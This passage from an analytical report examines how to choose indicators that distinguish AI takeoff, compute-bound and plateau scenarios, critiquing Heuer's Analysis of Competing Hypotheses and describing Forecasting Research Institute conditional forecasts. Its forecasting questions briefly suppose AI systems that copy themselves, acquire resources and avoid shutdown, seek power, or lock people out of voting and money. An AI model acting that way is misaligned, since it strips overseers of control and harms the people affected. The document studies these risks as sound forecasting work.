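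CFG gives figures for two indicators. One is a score on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI on machine-learning research tasks, where 1 matches a strong reference solution. The assumed yearly gain is about 0.05 to 0.1 in the slower scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones, so the score can separate fast from slow progress, but not Arms Race from Diplomacy before 2027, because their paths are the same until then. The other is the compute used in the largest training run, which initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. Because CFG pairs the fastest takeoff with the fastest growth in compute, this figure can't show which of the two is driving progress. Plateau also combines technical limits with a shortage of funding, and in one of its endings a final large training run succeeds and progress picks up again. A stalled index would therefore fit Plateau without showing whether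 the stall was technical, financial or temporary.

The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, says its three scenarios are mutually exclusive and exhaustive. If that is right, their probabilities sum to 100% and evidence against two of them must favour the third. Indicators are most informative with such a set, but it is also the most vulnerable to the error in the example above. Unless one scenario means "everything else", the set leaves no probability for a future that fits none of the three.

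### Futures that are often missing

Four omissions matter most for the scenarios used here, because each would make a common indicator point the wrong way.

| Missing future | Reading it could produce | Scenario that would wrongly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate slowdown | Years without a new capability record | Plateau |
| Progress hidden inside AI companies | Released models improve only in step with compute | Compute-bound |
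| High capability with slow economic effect | Little change in productivity or employment | Plateau |
| Acceleration bought with research compute | Rising capability gain not explained by training compute | Takeoff |

In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, a major AI incident leads to a deliberate slowdown, and growth in training compute falls sharply. Hobbs and colleagues include a deliberate slowdown only as one possible cause of a stall, and the Government Office for Science leaves out UK policy responses so that departments can test their own. To tell a deliberate slowdown from a technical limit, an analyst would need to know whether companies had the money and chips for a larger training run but chose not to start one.

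Hidden progress is harder to deal with because it affects the measurements themselves. CFG defines its compute indicator to include models that companies never release, which is the right quantity, but outsiders can't measure it directly. If a company kept its best systems for its own research, public evidence could suggest that compute was limiting progress even during a takeoff. Any estimate of how likely slow public progress would be in a takeoff therefore has to account for secrecy.

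The third omission matters for anyone who uses economic statistics to judge AI capability. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used, but accepts that legal barriers, organisational habits or restricted access could prevent this. In that case, weak productivity growth is evidence about adoption, and only indirectly about what the best models can do.

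The last omission affects indicator A, which adjusts for the compute used to train models but not for the compute used in experiments. A company that buys four times as many chips for research may find better methods faster without any help from AI. A would then rise, and the rise would be mistaken for evidence of takeoff even though the progress was compute-bound. Whether something like this explains recent gains at Anthropic is disputed. Suppose a quarter of compute-bound futures are of this kind, and the likelihood of a rising A in them is 0.8. The overall likelihood of a rising A under compute-bound progress then goes from 0.2 to 0.35, and the likelihood ratio for takeoff falls from 4 to 2.3. If companies published figures for research compute, subtracting its effect from A would restore much of the difference.

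### How people judge what is not on the list

Adding "none of the above" to an incomplete set of scenarios may not be enough, because experiments suggest that people give it too little probability.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012) with reasons why a car fails to start. A fault tree sorts the things that can go wrong into branches. Their trees had four to eight branches, including a weak battery, a defective fuel system and "all other problems". In one experiment, experienced mechanics divided 100 imagined failures among seven branches, while a second group saw a tree with three of the branches removed. The failures from those three should all have moved to "all other problems", but that category grew only about half as much as it should have. College students were also insensitive to the omissions.

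Doctors make the same mistake about patients. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis and two more diagnoses. The first group gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The second group gave a total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered the same illnesses. Leaving out three plausible diagnoses roughly doubled the probability given to gastroenteritis, from 16% to 31%.

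In a second experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for a man with a heart attack, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Their average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. AI forecasters could easily repeat this error if one team estimated the chance of a takeoff, another of compute-bound progress and a third of a plateau.

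The possibilities listed can also change people's decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description named only sinusitis among the many possible diagnoses, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it. The judged probability of A rather than B is

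P(A rather than B) = support for A / (support for A + support for B)

Suppose four scenarios, one of them takeoff, each have a support of 1. Someone who weighs takeoff against the other three individually gives it a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. But a vague alternative such as "no takeoff" usually has less support than its parts considered separately. If it has half as much, the probability of takeoff becomes 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. Judging all four scenarios this way gives probabilities that add up to 160%.

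Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of students for the chance that the heart patient would survive his hospital stay and another for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%. The students were therefore not simply overrating whatever they were asked about, as they might if they took the question as a hint that the outcome was likely. The error appears when one side of the comparison is a specific possibility and the other combines several.

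Evidence that fits every hypothesis can push the sum of people's probabilities further above 100%. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) told 115 people at Stanford about one course that a social-science student had taken, and asked how likely each of four majors was. Only 7 of the 115 gave probabilities that summed to 100% or less. The totals were higher for statistics, which suits all four majors, than for modern physics, which suits none of them well. Koehler and colleagues propose that strong support for one hypothesis makes people examine its alternatives less carefully.

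Like the statistics course, a new benchmark record fits all the scenarios. After each record, people who consider only takeoff may become more confident in it, and people who consider only compute-bound progress may become more confident in that, even though the record doesn't help distinguish between the two.

### Remedies and their limits

The residual scenario needs a real probability and a likelihood for each reading. In the example, a residual could replace "checkable tasks only" at the same 20%. Nobody knows how likely A is to rise in a future that nobody has described, so 0.5 is a natural starting point. If A rises, the probability of takeoff is then 51%, compared with 69% under three scenarios and 44% under the full four. Varying the residual likelihood from 0.2 to 0.8 moves the probability of takeoff from 60% to 44%. This wide range reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure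 of 69%.

The experiments suggest trying to list what the residual contains before setting its prior. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. Asking for frequencies might also help, since Tversky and Koehler found the excess smaller for frequencies than for probabilities. It would not remove the error, because the mechanics made it even when dividing up 100 cases. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three reasons why "all other" gets too little weight: the missing causes don't come to mind, the category is ambiguous, or people trust the list they have been given. Examples would help with the first, a clearer definition with the second, and a warning that the list is incomplete with the third.

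Reserving some probability for unlisted scenarios can reduce confidence in the listed ones. But even when that probability is well judged, it comes with no indicators to watch, and a government can't use it to decide what to prepare for.

Splitting scenarios by cause is more informative. A plateau could be split into a technical limit, a funding collapse and a deliberate halt, which would look alike on a capability index but differ in company spending. But splitting also changes people's judgements. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two. A set with three kinds of takeoff and one kind of plateau will therefore tend to make takeoff seem more likely. One safeguard is to estimate the probability of the whole scenario first, divide it among the parts, and compare the result with separate estimates of each part. Splitting also creates more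 pairs of scenarios to tell apart. Three scenarios make 3 pairs, but eight make 28, and few indicators will separate all of them.

The probability of a scenario added late has to be updated on the earlier readings too. If the analyst who had reached 69% for takeoff inserted the new scenario at 20% without this update, takeoff would fall to 55%. The correct figure is 44%, because the rise in A was also likely under the new scenario, which raises that scenario's probability above 20%. The analyst can make this correction with a record of past readings and their likelihoods.

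The third remedy is to treat a reading that is improbable under every listed scenario as evidence against the set. Suppose a reading has a probability of 2% in a takeoff, 1% under compute-bound progress and 0.5% in a plateau. With only these three scenarios and the original priors, the reading raises the probability of a takeoff from 30% to 50%, even though it was very unlikely in a takeoff. Suppose the set also has a residual scenario, covering any future outside the list, with a prior of 10%, and the other priors are scaled down to fit. If the reading has a 25% probability under the residual, the residual rises to 70% and takeoff falls from 27% to 15%. If that probability is only 5%, the residual still rises to 32%.

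To use surprising readings as evidence that a scenario is missing, the analyst has to decide beforehand what counts as surprising, because any sufficiently exact reading, such as an index score to three decimal places, is improbable under every scenario. Surprises also happen by chance. If an analyst watches 20 independent indicators, and each has a 5% chance of an alarming reading even when the set is complete, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

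The test also misses futures that closely resemble a listed scenario. In the example of checkable tasks, the three-scenario analyst assigns a 35% probability to a rise in A, so a rise would not be surprising. Only someone who had already thought of the missing future, or had collected an indicator like C for another reason, would notice the omission.

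## Rating evidence in a matrix: Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Few analysts put a number on every likelihood. Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which appears in both American and British intelligence manuals, lets them compare hypotheses using plus and minus signs instead. In the first half, analysts find the evidence that separates the hypotheses, which is also the task in choosing indicators. In the second half, they rank the hypotheses by adding up the marks, which can give badly wrong answers.

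### The eight steps

In the first step of Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), a group of analysts with different views lists every hypothesis they can think of before judging any of them. They should drop a hypothesis only if there is positive evidence against it, because a lack of evidence in its favour may just mean that someone is hiding the evidence. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication of a test in the near term. Heuer thinks analysts using ACH would have listed the hypothesis "India is preparing a test and concealing it", and an absence of visible preparations is no evidence against that.

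In step 2, the analysts list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything that should have happened but did not. In step 3, they draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark how well each item fits each hypothesis.

Analysts fill in the matrix one row at a time, so that they have to ask whether each item of evidence would also fit the rival hypotheses. If they worked down the column of a favourite hypothesis, they would see only what fits it. In Heuer's invented example, the question is whether Iraq will retaliate for the United States bombing its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein that he won't retaliate fits every hypothesis, since he might say so either way. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more likely if he is planning something.

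In step 4, the analyst rewords or merges hypotheses where necessary and deletes the rows that fit all of them, because a long list of such rows could make any hypothesis look well supported. The analyst keeps a separate record of the deleted rows.

In step 5, the analysts work down the columns and prefer the hypothesis with the fewest minuses. Heuer argues that no amount of fitting evidence can prove a hypothesis, because the same evidence may also fit a rival, while a single item that clearly conflicts with a hypothesis may be enough to reject it. He calls the result "only a rough ranking" and says the analyst must make the decision rather than leave it to the matrix.

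In the last three steps, analysts recheck the few items of evidence that the conclusion depends on most (step 6), report how likely every hypothesis is, not only the most likely one (step 7), and specify which future events would change their minds (step 8). Those events function as signposts.

### A matrix for the AI scenarios

The matrix below gives illustrative ratings for eight observations from 2025 and 2026. Four of them (spending, code, puzzle scores and model designs) come from the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, an online outlook last updated on 6 August 2026. A plus means we would expect the observation if the scenario were true, a minus means we would not, and a question mark means nobody can say.

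| Observation | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau by 2028 | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claude Fable 5.2 sets a new ECI record | + | + | + | ? |
| 2. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year | + | + | + | ? |
| 3. Four US cloud companies invest over $600 billion in 2026 | + | + | + | ? |
| 4. AI writes about 90% of Anthropic's code | + | + | + | ? |
| 5. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, reaches 84.6% | + | + | + | ? |
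| 6. METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months instead of every seven, without a matching acceleration in the chip stock | + | − | − | ? |
| 7. No fundamentally new model design is in production use | − | + | + | ? |
| 8. Neither of the two top models meets Epoch AI's standard for its own staff | − | + | + | ? |

Only rows 6, 7 and 8 remain after deletion. The first five would appear in most arguments that AI is advancing quickly, which is true, but they don't help show which scenario is arriving.

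The wording of the plateau scenario affects which rows stay in the matrix. If the scenario meant a plateau that had already begun, rows 1 and 5 would get a minus in that column and stay. But it means a plateau that begins by the end of 2028, so progress in 2026 counts little against it. In step 4, Heuer's instruction to reconsider the hypotheses therefore matters as much as the deletion of rows.

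In the three remaining rows, takeoff has two minuses, and compute-bound progress and plateau have one each. The residual scenario, "none of the above", has none, so it ranks first under Heuer's rule. It would rank first whatever the evidence, because a scenario that makes no predictions can't conflict with an observation. Anyone who includes it, as advised, has to leave it out of the count or give it likelihoods.

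### The appliedAI Institute's live outlook

The appliedAI Institute's three projections for the 36 months from 2026 are Plateau (5% probability), Continued Pace (50%) and Accelerated Pace (45%). They differ only in how fast capability improves, so Accelerated Pace could come from AI automating AI research, from a new model design or from larger training runs that work better than expected. Evidence for Accelerated Pace is therefore not necessarily evidence for a software-driven takeoff.

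The outlook follows four drivers: model architectures, AI agents, the automation of research and development, and robotics. For each driver, it describes what to expect under each projection. It also tracks 21 signals, such as benchmark scores and robot prices. Four are labelled with the projection or projections they favour, and the rest have labels such as "Rapid improvement". AI tools produce the current readings, and the institute's experts review them. The result resembles a partly filled ACH matrix, without the counting.

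One row covers investment in computing infrastructure, which the outlook labels a "Strong P2-P3 signal", meaning that it favours both Continued Pace and Accelerated Pace. It therefore can't distinguish between those two projections, which together have 95% of the probability. Companies can keep spending for some time after returns have shrunk, so the spending doesn't rule out Plateau. Even if it did, Continued Pace would rise only from 50% to 53% and Accelerated Pace from 45% to 47%.

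The outlook also treats the compute build-out as a baseline condition common to all three projections, and excludes it from the drivers for that reason, so the build-out should not then count as a strong signal. (The spending figure is also uncertain, since the outlook puts the same four companies' 2026 investment at over $600 billion in one place and over $350 billion in another.) A more useful question in the same row is whether each unit of compute is bringing larger or smaller gains, because the answer could distinguish between the projections.

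The ARC-AGI-2 row has a different fault. Its marker for Plateau is that scores stagnate below 50%, but the current score in the outlook is already 84.6%, so the marker would count against a plateau even if progress stopped tomorrow. A useful marker would need a date and a threshold above the current score, and preferably a harder test, because scores on this one can't rise much further.

Other rows have similar problems. Deployment of 50,000 humanoid robots a year is part of the description of Continued Pace, but it is also listed among events that would shift probability towards Accelerated Pace. The same result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, appears under both agents and research automation, so a reader could count it twice.

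The row on agents is better because the scenarios differ on something researchers measure. Under Continued Pace, agents work on their own for hours, and under Accelerated Pace they routinely manage work lasting several days. The outlook assumes that the time horizon doubles about every seven months and expects two-week tasks by 2029, but at the pace METR reported in November 2026, models would reach two weeks in spring 2027. This favours Accelerated Pace, although less than it might seem, because METR's figure is for tasks that models complete only half the time, which is too unreliable to count as routine.

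The institute gives reasons for its three probabilities, including company leaders' forecasts and the scale of investment, but it gives no likelihoods for the signals and no rule for combining them. Readers who disagree with the 45% can't tell which row they disagree about, or work out how far a new reading should change that figure.

### How counting contradicts Bayes' theorem

Replacing the marks in the three surviving rows with likelihoods shows what the count leaves out. Row 6 is a rough public version of indicator A, so it uses the earlier likelihoods for a rising A. The other likelihoods are invented, and a minus means anything less than 50% likely.

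| | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 6: horizon growing faster, chips not | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Row 7: no new design in production | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Row 8: top models below Epoch AI's standard | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Minuses | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prior | 27% | 45% | 18% | 10% |
| Posterior | 42% | 39% | 4% | 15% |

Takeoff ranks last by the count of inconsistencies but narrowly first by Bayes' theorem. Rows 7 and 8 each favor compute-bound progress over takeoff by 1.5 to 1, or 2.25 to 1 together, while row 6 favors takeoff by 4 to 1. The rankings differ because the count gives every inconsistency equal weight, so two weak ones outweigh one strong one.

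The count also gives compute-bound progress and a plateau the same rank, although compute-bound progress is about ten times as probable. Heuer allows a double minus for very strong conflicts. Using one for both scenarios in row 6 ties takeoff, compute-bound progress and plateau at two minuses each.

Deleting a row can also lose information. Row 5, the puzzle score, has a plus in every column, but a plus means only "expected", which covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose the score was 90% likely in a takeoff, 60% likely under both compute-bound progress and a plateau, and 50% likely under the residual. Putting the row back then raises the probability of takeoff from 42% to 53%. ACH deletes the row, and keeping it wouldn't change the ranking because ACH counts only minuses.

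Heuer's argument for counting minuses works when an observation nearly contradicts a scenario. If an observation has a probability near zero under a scenario, it outweighs almost any number of others. Hardly any evidence about AI is this decisive. A takeoff makes a weak result on Epoch AI's tasks less likely, but one could still occur because companies might not have released their best models, or the tasks might be unusual.

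### Tests with analysts

Whether these faults matter in practice depends on how people use the method. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested it on 50 trainees at a British intelligence organisation, who had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. A randomly chosen half received a half-day of ACH training and were told to use the method. The other half could work however they liked.

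The task was to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke. They also knew what percentage of each tribe had each characteristic. These figures are enough to calculate the right answer and compare it with the strict count below, which gives a tribe one minus for every fact that is true of less than 50% of its members.

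| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Minuses | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Probability by Bayes' theorem | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

The count ties the most likely tribe with the two least likely and ranks the second most likely tribe last. Giving double minuses to facts that are only 10% likely produces the same tie.

Two of the facts, that the man has a job and that he is not of high social status, are unlikely for every tribe, so they get a minus in all four columns. An analyst who deleted both for that reason would raise the probability of Conda from 46% to 57%, because each fact is 2.5 times as likely for Acanda or Bango as for Conda or Dengo.

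In the experiment, 9 of the 25 ACH analysts chose Conda, compared with 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in each group. Dhami and colleagues found ties between tribes in 20 of the 25 ACH rankings, but in only 3 of the 16 rankings they could examine from the untrained group. Only 3 ACH analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 untrained analysts. Without those shares, the 12 facts would make Acanda the most likely tribe. ACH gives no weight to how plausible the hypotheses were beforehand, and the US National Academies list this among the possible objections to the method.

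ACH did improve some habits. Twenty of the trained analysts considered how diagnostic the facts were, compared with 8 of the others, and 15 checked how sensitive their conclusion was to changes, compared with 1. These are the most encouraging results for anyone choosing indicators. The results for step 8 are less encouraging, because 27 of the 68 future indicators that 18 ACH analysts named could have either supported or undermined the conclusion, depending on the circumstances.

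Most of the trained analysts did not follow the counting rule. Only 5 relied on minuses alone, while 19 added up evidence both for and against. Following the rule would not have produced the right answer on this task, because the strict count ends in a three-way tie. The analysts' misuse of ACH is therefore a weaker objection to the experiment than the unequal population shares, which put a method without priors at a disadvantage. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

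Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used a larger sample and vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases of graffiti, each the work of either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check that called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", plus two informants with reliability ratings. Participants first gave the probability they attached to each of these terms, which let the researchers calculate what each person should conclude given their own probabilities.

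The participants who used ACH did no better on any measure. In both groups, the probabilities people gave for the two possibilities added up to more than 100%. Both groups were also too cautious. Their answers averaged 13 percentage points from 50%, but their own figures implied 33. The six cases were three pairs with the labels swapped, so a consistent person would have given mirror-image answers. ACH users were off by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a small difference that could be due to chance.

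The ACH users also gave weight to evidence they considered worthless. When they thought an informant was no more accurate than a coin toss, their ratings still shifted towards what the informant had said, by about 30% as much as for a perfectly reliable source. Karvetski and Mandel warn that three such informants might cancel out one good one. Someone filling in an AI matrix could likewise let three rumours about a laboratory cancel out one careful measurement.

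There is a little evidence for ACH. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 24 people, in which ACH reduced the tendency to favour an initial hypothesis among those without experience of analysis. It did not reduce this bias among experienced analysts, who showed less of it to begin with.

### Defences and repairs

Defenders of ACH can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Heuer says the matrix leaves an audit trail, showing others which evidence an analyst used and how. If two analysts disagree, they can find and discuss the cell where their ratings differ. The experiments above tested people working alone on tidy problems, where these advantages hardly matter. The advantages could matter a lot in a dispute over AI scenarios, since people who disagree about takeoff often agree about the facts and differ over what each scenario predicts.

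However, the evidence for these advantages is thin. In the tribes experiment, 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached final conclusions that did not match their own matrices. A reviewer could have spotted the mismatch, but the matrices did not record how those analysts had reached their answers. As for discussion, Dhami and colleagues mention a study of nine groups of three students who used a shared version of ACH. Bias remained in all nine groups, though the study had no comparison group without ACH.

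Some variants change what analysts enter in the cells. One software version scores each inconsistency from half a point to four points, depending on its strength and on the reliability and relevance of the evidence. This helps when some evidence is worth more than other evidence, but the score still leaves out evidence that is consistent with a hypothesis. Another variant, from the US research organisation MITRE, is meant for cases of possible deception. Pope and Jøsang repeat its example of an oil-producing country where inspectors detect krypton gas. Krypton suggests a uranium enrichment programme, but oil companies also use it to test pipelines for leaks. An analyst who considers only how well krypton fits enrichment will miss this, so the variant also has analysts estimate how likely the gas would be without an enrichment programme.

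The most important repair is to write in each cell the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true, which Heuer suggests as an option in step 3. The matrix then becomes a table of likelihoods like those in the earlier sections, which can be multiplied together and combined with priors. Pope and Jøsang's software works similarly, but it also treats evidence that helps cause an outcome differently from evidence that only results from it.

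The multiplication is essential. Adding the raw percentages in the tribes problem, as some of the untrained analysts did, gives Acanda and Conda the same total, although Conda is more than five times as probable. Yet Dhami and colleagues cite a British Defence Intelligence manual in which analysts convert each likelihood to a score from 0 to 4 and add the scores.

Probabilities also give a better rule for deleting rows. An analyst could drop a row only if the likelihood ratio for every pair of scenarios is between about 4/5 and 5/4, which is Good's limit of one deciban. The puzzle score would stay in the AI matrix because its likelihood ratio is 1.5 for takeoff over each of the other two named scenarios.

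People may need some training to use probabilities well. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 analysts similar sets of problems before and immediately after a short lesson. Their probabilities became more consistent with each other and with Bayes' theorem. Practice may explain part of the gain, and the second test came too soon to show whether the gain lasts.

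A better formula doesn't guarantee better answers either. In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that neither ACH nor a method based on Bayes' theorem made people's judgements more accurate. ACH users also treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so more when the overlap was easier to see. The same could easily happen with rows 1 and 5 of the AI matrix, since a better model tends to raise both scores.

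## Obtaining likelihoods from expert forecasts

Nearly all the likelihoods in the examples so far are made up. Experts can supply real ones, but "how probable would this benchmark score be if progress were compute-bound?" is an awkward question to answer. Forecasting researchers mostly ask instead how probable the scenario is today, how probable it would be if the indicator read yes, and how probable if it read no. The likelihood ratio for either reading is the scenario's odds after that reading divided by its odds today.

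### From conditional forecasts to a ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives takeoff a 30% probability today, 60% if an indicator resolves yes at the end of 2027, and 20% if it resolves no. The odds of takeoff today are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. After a yes they would be 0.60/0.40, or 1.5, which is 3.5 times today's odds, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 for takeoff. After a no they would be 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, so a no has a likelihood ratio of 0.58, or about 1.7 to 1 against takeoff.

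These ratios compare takeoff with all its rivals combined. To get a ratio for each pair, the forecaster has to divide 100% among the scenarios in each forecast. If takeoff, compute-bound progress and plateau are at 30%, 50% and 20% today and would be at 60%, 30% and 10% after a yes, the ratio for takeoff over compute-bound progress is (60/30)/(30/50), or 3.3. The ratio for compute-bound progress over plateau is 1.2.

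The interviewer can check whether the three answers are consistent by also asking for the probability of a yes. Today's probability of takeoff must equal the average of the probabilities after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely each result is. If a yes is 25% likely, the answers are consistent, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. If the forecaster thinks a yes is 50% likely, the average is 40%, so at least one answer has to change. Lowering the chance of a yes to 25% keeps the likelihood ratio at 3.5. Raising today's probability of takeoff to 40% reduces the ratio to 2.25, and lowering the probability after a yes to 40% reduces it to 1.6. Because the ratio depends on which answer changes, the interviewer should ask the forecaster which one to revise instead of rescaling the numbers afterwards.

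### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, has used conditional forecasts both to find indicators and to score them. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Conditional Trees*. They chose human extinction caused by AI before 2100 as the outcome, so their results bear only indirectly on takeoff or plateau, but the same steps would work for either scenario.

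The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were experts on AI or existential risk, mostly worried ones, and three were superforecasters, generalists with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Each interviewee estimated the risk of extinction and then brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely by a given date, usually 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee picked the best event and said what the risk would be if it happened. Repeating this for two later dates produced a chain of increasingly alarming events. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

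Most of these events were too vague to forecast, so FRI's staff wrote exact conditions for them. One expert worried about AI preventing people from controlling their own lives. In the finished question, this counts as having happened if, for example, AI systems keep at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The staff also adjusted thresholds that made a yes or a no almost certain.

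This produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, who all put the risk of extinction below 1% at that stage, spent about a minute on each. McCaslin and colleagues then chose a shorter list, and the same eight spent about 20 minutes on each question in it. Eleven worried experts each rated a random part of the shorter list.

The score is the mutual information between the question and the outcome, as a percentage of the forecaster's initial uncertainty about the outcome. A score of 100% would mean that the answer removes all of that uncertainty. On this scale, the earlier indicator A would score about 20% and the new benchmark record about 3%.

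| Event | By | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel or housing | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that was seeking power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
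| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| High AI spending, with little political attention to safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No highly capable AI that also passes tests of alignment (doing what people intend) | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. The best popular question scored 0.28%, and one about language models playing chess scored 0.00%. The comparison somewhat favored the interview questions, because the superforecasters' own quick ratings had helped select them, while the others were chosen for their popularity.

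The ranking within the table is much less secure. On the lockout question, one superforecaster scored 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. That forecaster gave the lockout a probability of 0.5% and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Inverting these answers gives a likelihood ratio of about 111. It also implies that half of all futures in which AI causes extinction by 2100 include a mass lockout by 2030. The forecaster may not have believed that, and an interviewer who did the inversion on the spot could have asked whether they did.

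The survey used a looser check. It asked forecasters for three probabilities and required only that the risk of extinction exceed the probability of the event multiplied by the risk of extinction given the event. Forecasters often failed even this check at first. In the takeoff example, a 45% chance of a yes would pass, since 0.45 × 60% is 27%, but it would imply only a 5% chance of takeoff after a no.

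McCaslin and colleagues also asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four top questions. If all four alarming events happened, the group's risk estimate would rise 10.7-fold. Multiplying the average increases for each question alone gives a rise of about 1,400-fold. Part of the difference comes from the averaging method and part from overlap between the events.

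### Moving one person and bringing two camps together

The experts and superforecasters in that study disagreed about both the risk and which questions were informative. FRI had looked at this more closely in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find what would settle their dispute. Eleven people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks on it in April and May 2023 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31.

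The participants debated on an online forum and held video calls with members of the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their forecasts, mostly by 2030. They and FRI's staff came up with about 250 cruxes. The participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of the four most promising.

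All this barely changed the participants' minds. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited the political response to AI that spring, rather than anything a sceptic had told them.

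One of the best cruxes for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. If there were no such finding, the other camp would be reassured, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. But Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap between the median pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

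For at least half of the participants in each camp, some question was still 5–10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the lower end with someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and sees a 20% chance that the question resolves yes. A yes would lower their forecast to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. That yes has a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1 against catastrophe, so an indicator can score low even when one of its answers would be strong evidence, if that answer is unlikely.

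FRI uses two measures. Value of information is how much the answer to a question should change one person's forecast, and value of discrimination is how much it should reduce the disagreement between two people. For example, if a believer in takeoff gives it a 60% probability and a doubter gives it 10%, they disagree by 50 points.

| Indicator | Believer after yes / no | Doubter after yes / no | Gap after yes / no |
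|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only the believer | 80% / 40% | 10% / 10% | 70 / 30 points |
| Brings them together | 70% / 20% | 30% / 5% | 40 / 15 points |

The believer thinks a yes is 50% likely for the first indicator. If the doubter agrees, they should still expect a gap of 50 points between their forecasts. In general, two people who agree on how likely a yes is can't expect the gap in percentage points to shrink, because each person's forecasts after the reading must average out to that person's forecast today. The second indicator works because the believer puts a yes at 80% and the doubter at 20%, so either reading will surprise one of them. To settle a dispute about takeoff, one should therefore look for indicators for which the two sides disagree about how likely a yes is. A government with a single view can simply choose the most informative indicator.

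Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI did not seem to be strong cruxes, although people often discuss them. The worried group cared most about research on alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and harmful behaviour by AI. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another forecaster's chain of events and filling in one's own probabilities. This could help show whether two people disagree about the probabilities or about which events matter.

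The sceptics and the worried group disagreed mostly about what would happen after 2030. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group, and no indicator due by 2030 will help much in deciding between those dates.

### What a panel of experts expects

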